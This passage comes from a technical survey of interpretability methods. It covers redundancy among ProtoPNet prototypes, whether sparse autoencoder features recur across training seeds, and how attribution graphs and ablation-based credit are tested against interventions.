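and lies between 0 and 1. A ratio of 1 means that no other prototype can make up for the loss, while a ratio near 0 means that the others can almost completely replace it. In the two-prototype example, the ratio is 0.04. For exact duplicates H has no inverse, but removing one of them costs nothing, so the ratio is 0.

### Reducing redundancy

Researchers have tried several ways to make prototypes less redundant. The following table compares some of them, each with a standard ProtoPNet from the same study. The studies all used the same dataset of 200 bird species but different networks and training methods, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

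| Approach | Study | Accuracy | Effect on redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for prototypes that are not perpendicular (TesNet) | Zhu and colleagues | 88.2% to 90.4% | Distinctiveness rises from 12% to 82% |
| Sharing prototypes between classes (ProtoPool) | Zhu and colleagues | 88.2% to 89.9% | Distinctiveness rises from 12% to 90% |
| Sharing prototypes between classes (ProtoPool) | Schlinge and colleagues | 70.2% to 67.3% | Active prototypes per image fall from 1,348 to 168 |
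| Merging similar prototypes after training (ProtoPShare) | Lin and Wright | 76.1% to 74.4% | Diversity rises from 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Pruning background prototypes | Schlinge and colleagues | 70.2% to 69.1% | Active prototypes per image fall from 1,348 to 1,262 |
| Matching altered views, positive weights only (PIP-Net) | Schlinge and colleagues | 70.2% to 74.0% | Active prototypes per image fall from 1,348 to 68 |
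| A separate attention head for each prototype in a class (DAPL) | Lin and Wright | 76.1% to 81.6% | Diversity rises from 0.15 to 0.28 |

Schlinge and colleagues count a prototype as active if its activation is more than a tenth of the highest. Most active prototypes have no effect on a given class score. In their ProtoPNet, 99.3% of the last layer's weights were practically zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per class. But a decision depends on the scores of all 200 classes, so prototypes with no weight for the winning class can still affect the outcome.

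Diversity penalties have large measured effects, but the comparisons don't isolate them. TesNet also differs from ProtoPNet in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues say only that the penalty may explain TesNet's higher score. TesNet's distinctiveness also depends on the number of prototypes, and was only 41% with three per class instead of five.

Lin and Wright's DAPL changes the architecture and adds a penalty. Each of a class's ten prototypes receives its input from a different attention head, and the penalty pushes the prototypes of different heads apart. A moderate penalty worked best. A second penalty, for focusing on the background, raised diversity further, to 0.43, with almost no change in accuracy, but it requires an outline of the bird in the training images.

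*Sharing* reduces the number of prototypes the most. Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPool had 205 prototypes for the 200 bird species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000. But it focused on the background the most of the three kinds of network they tested, perhaps because different species appear against similar backgrounds. It was less accurate than ProtoPNet on birds and slightly more accurate on cars. Removing a shared prototype is also harder to interpret, because it can change the scores of several classes.

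Chen and colleagues proposed *pruning* prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, reasoning that these usually represent background. In Schlinge and colleagues' experiment, pruning removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and the rest focused on the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which Schlinge and colleagues interpret as a sign that the pruned prototypes had mattered. However, the drop was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

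These studies measure where prototypes focus and how many are active, but not how well the data determine their weights. Prototypes that focus on separate body parts can still have high activations on the same images, and their weights would then remain interchangeable. After applying any of these remedies, an analyst should recompute the ellipsoid to see whether the ranges have narrowed.

The most radical option is to base each class score on a single prototype, so that no credit has to be divided among prototypes. None of these three comparisons includes such a design. In the two-prototype example, a network that used only the first prototype would have a loss just 0.007 above the minimum, and so would a network that used only the second. Each would give all the credit to its one prototype, but the training data would give no reason to prefer either attribution.

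## Testing whether dictionary features recur across training runs

The prototypes in a ProtoPNet are part of the network, so everyone who studies the same trained network works with the same prototypes. An analyst has to learn dictionary features in a separate step, and repeating that step with another random seed may produce different features, and therefore different attributions, for the same network.

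### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a latent vector x into a sparse code z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the code:

z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The matching row of W determines how strongly an input activates that feature, and b is a learned offset. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In a ReLU autoencoder, it sets the negative ones to zero, and a lasso penalty during training pushes many of the others to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

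Training starts with random values for W, D and b and adjusts them to bring x̂ close to x, often using hundreds of millions of latent vectors. The reconstruction error has many local minima, so two seeds can lead to different dictionaries with similar errors.

When a dictionary decomposes the input to the last layer, feature i contributes zᵢ(w · dᵢ) to a class's logit, where zᵢ is the feature's code, dᵢ is its direction and w holds the weights for the class. To be sure that an attribution will recur, an analyst needs to know that both the directions and the codes recur.

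### Why sparsity can make a code unique

A dictionary of 4,096 features for 768-dimensional latent vectors has thousands of null directions. But moving along a null direction usually activates many more features, so limiting the number of active features can leave only one possible decomposition.

The *spark* of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. If the spark is greater than 2k, every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, a condition the four-point example did not meet. A latent vector then has at most one exact code with k or fewer active features. If z and z′ are two such codes for the same vector, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the columns they multiply are independent, z = z′.

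The earlier units A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) have a spark of 3, because any two of them are linearly independent but all three are not. Codes with one active unit are unique, but codes with two may not be. For example, (2, 1) equals both 2A + B and A + C.

In d dimensions, any d + 1 columns are dependent, so the condition can hold only if k is at most d/2, or 384 active features when d is 768. Randomly drawn directions satisfy the condition with probability one, however large the dictionary is. In practice, though, a large change in the code can produce only a small reconstruction error, as with near-duplicate units.

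The *restricted isometry property* measures this. A dictionary with columns of length one has the property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ is zero, the features in every such set are perpendicular. If δ is less than 1, the spark is greater than 2k.

Suppose two k-sparse codes both rebuild a target to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, which gives

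‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

With ε = 0.01 and perpendicular features, the codes can differ by at most 0.02. If two of the features have a cosine similarity of 0.98, then 1 − δ is at most 0.02, and the limit rises to at least 0.14.

These arguments apply when the dictionary is known. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem to the case where the dictionary must also be learned. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly with k-sparse codes, they are the same except for the order and scaling of their features. The theorem uses k × C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 4,096 features and 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁴ examples.

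Far fewer examples may be enough. In a test with 16 known features and three active, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but Song and colleagues used only 50,000 and recovered the features with an average similarity of about 0.97. The requirement of exact reconstruction is a bigger obstacle because autoencoders trained on real networks always leave some error, so experiments are needed to test whether their features recur.

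### How to run the test

The usual test follows the procedure of Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, with a comparison of codes added at the end:

1. Train at least two autoencoders on the same latent vectors in the same order, with the same settings but different initial weights.
2. Scale every direction to length one, and compute the cosine similarity between each direction in one dictionary and each direction in the other.
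3. Match the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching efficiently.
4. Compare the matched directions, either by their average similarity or by the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7.
5. Run both encoders on the same new inputs, put the codes in the matched order and compare them.

For the last step, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) measures overlap by dividing the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either. If each code has 40 active features and they share 20, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. The paper also measures the distance between the two codes as a fraction of their average length, which captures differences in activation size.

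The seeds in step 1 have to differ. Paulo and Belrose report that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another team found good matches between dictionaries for neighboring layers.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above what chance would give in hundreds of dimensions, but two features that similar can still receive very different credit. For example, if the matched directions are (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.714) and a class has weights w = (1, −1), then at an activation of 1 the first feature contributes 1 to the logit and the second contributes −0.014. An analyst who cares about a particular class should also compare w · dᵢ for the matched features.

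### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose used different random seeds to train dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They matched features between seeds twice, by decoder directions and by encoder rows. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two seeds shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features.

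Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match under another seed had a similarity of only 0.10. Ease of interpretation is therefore poor evidence that a feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the latent space but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

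Song and colleagues dispute the pessimism. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features on another part of Pythia-160M and found an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched directions. Consistency depended strongly on how often a feature was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
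| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Matched features with high similarity also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the explanations of two matched features agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.71.

The average similarity can be 0.80 even when many features don't recur. For example, if three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80, but a quarter of the features would have no close match. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the one with the highest average, so their figure shows what careful tuning can achieve.

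Dictionary size also affects how consistently features recur across runs. In artificial data with 80 true features, dictionaries of 160 features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. Several learned directions can fit the same true feature, and each run may find a different selection of them. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, similarity was lower both to the true features (0.75) and between dictionaries (0.60).

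### Stable directions with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their proof uses a dictionary with two pairs of directions in the same plane. For example, a dictionary could contain A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), P = (0.8, 0.6) and Q = (0.6, 0.8), with two features active at a time. The target (1, 1) equals both A + B and 0.714P + 0.714Q, so two encoders could share this dictionary and produce identical reconstructions with no active feature in common. With class weights (1, 2), the encoder using the first pair would credit A with 1 and B with 2, while the other would credit P with 1.43 and Q with 1.57.

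The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The proof constructs one whose directions all lie in a space of just k dimensions, which makes it much more crowded than a useful dictionary would be. The experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

Nelson and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 features for Pythia-160M, with 40 active at a time. The standard TopK model had an average direction similarity of 0.813 but a code overlap of 0.398, meaning that two codes for the same input shared about 23 of their 40 active features. The distance between the two codes was about half their average length.

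Part of this disagreement arises because the directions themselves varied somewhat. A test on artificial data separates the effect of the directions from that of the encoder more clearly. One type of autoencoder had a direction similarity of 0.935 but a code overlap of 0.487. Keeping its dictionaries but replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects features one at a time, raised the overlap to 0.914. The trained encoders had therefore failed to recover codes that the dictionaries nearly determined.

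### Three remedies

Nelson and colleagues tried three changes, each added to the one before.

The first change was to allow negative activations. A standard dictionary often needs two opposite directions to represent one feature that can be positive or negative. With negative activations, one direction is enough. The new rule keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values.

Next, they added a penalty based on the restricted isometry property. A computer can't check every set of 2k features, because there are far too many. The penalty therefore considers only sets that occur in the data. For each input, it takes the set S of the 2k features with the largest values before σ removes any, and computes

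R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features in S. The penalty is zero if the features are perpendicular. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10 for sets of 80. The standard Pythia dictionaries scored 0.183, and the penalty reduced the score from 0.183 to 0.114 in models that already allowed negative activations.

The last change was a stronger encoder. A standard encoder calculates its code in one step, without accounting for possible overlap between active features. The new one repeats the calculation five times, using the previous code as an additional input each time.

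The researchers tested all versions on Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2:

| Autoencoder | Pythia: directions | Pythia: codes | Pythia: error | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: codes | DINOv2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| Negative activations | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |
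| With five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.191 |

Negative activations helped the most on Pythia, where they raised the code overlap to about 31 of 40 features. They barely changed the codes for DINOv2 and slightly increased the reconstruction error in both models. They also lowered Pythia's score from 0.381 to 0.330 in a test that removes a misleading correlation by setting a few features to zero. Nelson and colleagues suggest that zero may no longer mean that a feature is absent.

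The isometry penalty improved the codes for DINOv2 but made them worse for Pythia. Even on Pythia, it raised the code overlap for orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472. The penalty apparently made the dictionary easier to use, but the trained encoder did not benefit.

On artificial data with randomly drawn directions, the five-step encoder increased the code overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. On both real models, it had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest direction similarity and code overlap, so choosing an autoencoder by its reconstruction error would have selected the least consistent one. Nelson and colleagues think the inconsistency arises because training gets stuck in different solutions, not because the encoder lacks flexibility.

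They also prove that two runs must have nearly the same directions and codes if the reconstruction error is low, the isometry condition holds for the sets of features that occur together, and the features appear in sufficiently varied combinations. When they formalized the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that one assumption about this variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

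The condition on reconstruction error limits how far this theorem applies to current autoencoders. The latent vectors in these experiments have length one, so Pythia's average squared error of 0.166 means a typical distance of about 0.41 between a vector and its reconstruction. With errors of that size, the earlier bound would allow two codes to differ by about 0.8 even if all the features were perpendicular.

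### Features shared by small and large dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that there are definite features to find. They assume that every latent vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, weighted by nonnegative activations. They also assume the lower bound of the restricted isometry condition and inputs that cover every combination of K features with enough variety.

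Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same kind can rebuild all the latent vectors with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features for some inputs. A dictionary of the same size with the same K must be the original, apart from the order of its features.

By analogy, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. The vocabulary would be no smaller than one with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", and its descriptions would be longer.

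Real dictionaries are probably too small to contain every feature, so a second theorem covers a dictionary of m features whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Such a dictionary recovers every feature that is active more often than a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most frequent. This guarantee is weak because, if frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, it covers a number of features proportional to √m, and √m is only 64 for a dictionary of 4,096.

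Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. In all five dictionaries larger than the 4,096-feature one, they found matches with a similarity of at least 0.7 for 72.6% of its directions in one model and 69.4% in the other. When they compared activations instead of directions, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

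Dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text also shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, at most 15% of the directions were shared.

These results don't contradict the low figures for large dictionaries. About 70% of 4,096 is roughly 2,900 features, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. All of these could recur while most of the large dictionary changed from run to run. The theory suggests a similar pattern, because it guarantees recurrence only for the most frequent features.

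Dictionary size can also change which feature a contribution is attributed to. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active for nearly all the tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", because more specific features were active for those words instead. With 131,072 features, it was again active for almost all of them. An analyst using the 2,048-feature dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of the first letter. The effect disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries.

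### What happens to the features that don't recur

A feature that fails to reappear may be noise, or it may be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 dictionaries for the language model GPT-2. The dictionaries differed only in their initial weights, and each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

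On average, a feature in one dictionary had a match (a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

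Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features lie in a *subspace* (a lower-dimensional part of the latent space) that does recur. They illustrate this with artificial 32-dimensional data built from 100 true features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark is at most 3, far too low for the eight active features.

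In GPT-2, the effective rank of the unstable directions was about 60% of the latent dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set from one run also described the unstable sets from other runs well. But a subspace with 60% of the dimensions has far more dimensions than a plane, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The researchers acknowledge that their mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

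Where it does apply, an analyst can credit the group. In the example with A, B, P and Q, the individual credits depend on which pair the encoder uses, but the total is 3 for either pair.

Dictionaries trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 had few stable features, although automatic explanations of their features could still score well. The recurrence test therefore detected a problem that the explanation scores did not reveal.

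### Training dictionaries that agree

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, increasing the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2% of the features met the strict standard that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The figures for independent runs may be lower, because in two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started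 from different random weights, which suggests that they shared the same ones.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes dictionaries converge if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, neither of which data alone can ensure.

Another approach is to give the features a fixed order. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains a dictionary to reconstruct latent vectors from only its first few features as well as from all of them, so the most useful features should come first in every run. The paper presents a theorem that this method recovers the true features in order of frequency under the spark condition and exact sparsity.

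The claim about order doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Suppose one feature is active in 60% of inputs with a strength of 1, and another, perpendicular to it, is active in the remaining 40% with a strength of 10. When only one feature is available, the average squared error is 40 if the more frequent feature comes first and 0.6 if the rarer one does, so putting the rarer feature first better satisfies the training objective.

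A consistent order is also of limited value for attribution, since matching features across runs already removes differences in order. Better agreement between feature directions would matter more, but the results on that are mixed. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features, the first thousand or so were more consistent than in a similar method that orders features only in groups. Later features and the dictionary as a whole were less consistent. Ordered dictionaries may therefore suit an analyst who needs only the most important features.

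Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by combining runs. They pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed latent vectors almost as well as a standard one and contained few unstable features. The main drawback is having to train several dictionaries to get one.

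### Why the published figures differ

The studies measure recurrence in quite different ways:

| Study | Network | Features | Difference between runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Seed | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Seed | 42% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Seed | Average similarity 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Seed | Average similarity 0.81, code overlap 0.40 |
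| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Seed | Average reappearance 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models | 4,096 | Dictionary size | 69% to 73% in all larger dictionaries |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | Amount of data | 29% shared |

The choice of measure alone can greatly change the share of features counted as recurring. In the comparison that gave Ghosh and colleagues their figure of 29%, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 83% of the features, but most of these partners were not similar enough to pass the threshold. Counting agreement without the threshold can be misleading. In one pair from another comparison that met only this lower standard, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

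The measure explains only part of the gap. In Song and colleagues' experiment, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their dictionaries probably did agree more than those of Paulo and Belrose. Dictionary size is a likely reason, because Paulo and Belrose used dictionaries two to eight times as large and found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The two teams also studied different parts of Pythia-160M. Training time can't explain the gap, because longer training increases overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens.

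The type of network may also matter. Peng and colleagues study embedding models that produce one vector for each text, while the other studies use a vector for every token. Peng and colleagues propose testing their theory next on the internal activations of language models.

Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than ReLU ones, but three other teams found the opposite. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, a ReLU dictionary with about as many active features had almost no unstable features, compared with 10% for TopK. The ReLU dictionary also explained less of the variance in the latent vectors, 83% compared with 89%. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

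Since results vary so much with the setup, an analyst has to test the dictionary in question rather than rely on a published figure. For an attribution, the most relevant comparison is between the contributions zᵢ(w · dᵢ) of matched features on the inputs being explained. The analyst can report individual contributions for features that agree across seeds. If the total contribution of the remaining features also agrees, the analyst can report that total.

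## Testing the credit given to neurons and features

Once an analyst has divided the credit for an output among a chosen set of neurons or dictionary features, the next step is to test whether that credit predicts the effects of interventions. This test does not require retraining the network.

### How an attribution graph assigns credit

An *attribution graph* traces credit from the words of a prompt, through features in successive layers, to the logit of the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model completing an abbreviation. The prompt contains the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the abbreviation's first letter, "N", and the model adds "DAG". Paths in the graph run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to a feature that promotes "DAG".

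The analyst builds such a graph in five steps:

1. *Replace the activations with features.* A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A *transcoder* takes the place of each MLP layer. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the layer's input to imitate the layer's output.
2. *Add error nodes.* An *error node* holds the difference between the true output and the imitation. With these nodes, the replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on this prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.
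3. *Linearize.* The analyst holds the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for this prompt. Each feature's score before its activation function is then a sum of terms from earlier nodes.
4. *Score the edges and nodes.* The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times a weight. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes this weight as a product of the decoder direction of s, the linearized layers in between and the encoder row of t.
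5. *Prune.* The analyst discards nodes and edges that fall below a threshold.

A node can also affect the logit through other nodes. To account for this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering a node sum to one. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a logit gets 75% of its input from a feature and 25% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a word and half from a second error node. The word's influence on the logit is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The other 0.625 comes from the error nodes, which have no inputs, so the analyst can't trace it back to the prompt.

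Influence is computed from the absolute values of the edges, so it measures how much a node matters but not in which direction. Two features with edges of +5 and −5 to a logit both look important, although removing both would leave the logit unchanged. Predicting the effect of removing features therefore requires the signed edges.

The pruning threshold determines how much of the computation remains in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. Their completeness score is the share of influential nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or discarded nodes.

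| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score can be high even when few paths lead all the way back to the prompt. For another prompt, two kinds of transcoder had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but the share of influence that started at the prompt's words was 0.61 for one and only 0.37 for the other.

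### Whether the graph forecasts interventions

Error nodes guarantee that the replacement model exactly matches the original model on the original prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements without error nodes, using only prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The largest replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of these prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar test on an image generator. With transcoders in place of all 32 MLP layers and no error nodes, the generator still produced qualitatively the same images, though this is a fairly lenient standard.

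Interventions provide a stricter test. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects on later features. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs are therefore more useful for identifying which features matter than for predicting how much an output will change.

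One experiment shows both the success and the limits of such tests. When a model calculated 36 + 59, reversing the sign of the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final digit 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

These experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, so they could not detect effects that work by changing attention. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the word "National" has so little influence in the acronym graph.

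### When an intervention changes which features are active

Dictionaries with a TopK rule create another difficulty, because a small change in the encoder's scores can replace one active feature with another. Li defines a feature's *margin* as the distance its score must move for this to happen.

Suppose only the two highest-scoring features can be active, and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2, to 2.8. The third feature replaces the second, and the activations change from (5, 3, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9). A standard attribution graph keeps the original active features and predicts (5, 2.8, 0). Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted changes to all scores and then selects the top two again, which gives the right answer here.

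Li compared the two graphs on five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for neighboring layers of small Pythia language models. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li multiplied each active feature in the earlier layer by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and recomputed the next layer exactly. Zeroing one feature changed the next layer's set of active features in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted for at least about three quarters of the squared change in activations.

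The table gives the median error relative to the true change, so a forecast of no change would score 1.

| Dictionaries | Standard graph, feature zeroed | Margin graph, feature zeroed | Standard graph, feature at 90% | Margin graph, feature at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five public TopK pairs | 0.739 to 0.803 | 0.032 to 0.128 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Eight TopK pairs trained by Li | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
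| One public ReLU pair | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph does well with the ReLU dictionaries because their activations change gradually near zero instead of jumping. It also does well on small interventions, so a test that only changes features slightly would not reveal the problem.

The effect of removing several features at once is harder to predict. On one public pair, the margin graph's error rose from 0.347 for two features to 0.670 for all 16 active ones, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. A slower method, which averages derivatives along the path of the intervention and then selects features again, had an error of 0.124.

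Li then tested whether forecasting features better also improves forecasts of the output. Each prompt contained a subject and a distracting noun that differed from it in number, as in "The author near the cabinets". The output was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. For each intervention, Li inserted the forecast activations into the model, left the reconstruction error unchanged and ran the remaining layers. The results cover 4,893 interventions that changed the output by at least 0.034.

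| Activations inserted | Average error in the output change |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's forecast | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's forecast plus random features | 0.185 |
| Old activations (no change) | 0.237 |
| True new activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's forecast | 0.285 |

Even using the true activations did worse than assuming no change. The three-feature example shows how this can happen. If the features' directions are perpendicular, swapping the second feature for the third moves the rebuilt latent vector by about 4.2, although the score moved by only 0.2. In the real model, the reconstruction error also changes and cancels most of the excess, but Li's test kept it fixed. The result therefore shows that changes in feature activations can mislead when the analyst ignores the part of the latent vector that the features don't rebuild. It doesn't show that the margin graph picks the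 wrong features.

The output test covers one pair of dictionaries, one task and single features at the last position of a prompt. Li planned a second task but left it out because the model performed it too unreliably. Li set the criteria for success in advance, and the margin graph did not meet them.

Graphs also depend on the random seed, because their features do. When Li translated graphs from one seed to another, the translation recovered 85% of the original graph's squared size, but only 47% when restricted to the features active in the second graph.

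For a specific intervention, it may be best to compute the effect exactly instead of forecasting it. On a graphics processor, recomputing 48 interventions exactly took 2.9 milliseconds, while forecasting them with the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### What happens without the error nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested directly how much error nodes matter. Their sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M left 1% to 15% of the variance in its activations unexplained. They treated these errors as nodes alongside the features, estimated each node's effect on the choice of verb form, and kept the nodes above a threshold. The result is a *circuit*. To test it, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and computed

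faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (score of the full model − score with everything averaged)

If the full model scores 3, the circuit scores 2 and the fully averaged model scores 0.5, faithfulness is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

On held-out sentences, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. This comparison favors feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which stands for a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron.

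Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors in the latent vectors passed from layer to layer severely damaged performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern with another way of scoring nodes. This is probably because each attention or MLP layer only adds to the latent vector, so later layers can still use what was already there. An error in the latent vector includes everything the features have missed so far.

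The features were still important. Removing just a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node in place. But a circuit small enough to read can leave a lot out. For a case study, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and this circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

### Fitting credit to the results of ablations

An analyst can fit credit directly to the results of interventions, rather than derive it from a network's weights and then test it on interventions. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this with a method called COAR. They set a random 5% or 10% of a network's components to zero, recorded the output and repeated this many times. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the output from which components remained, and used each component's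 coefficient as its contribution.

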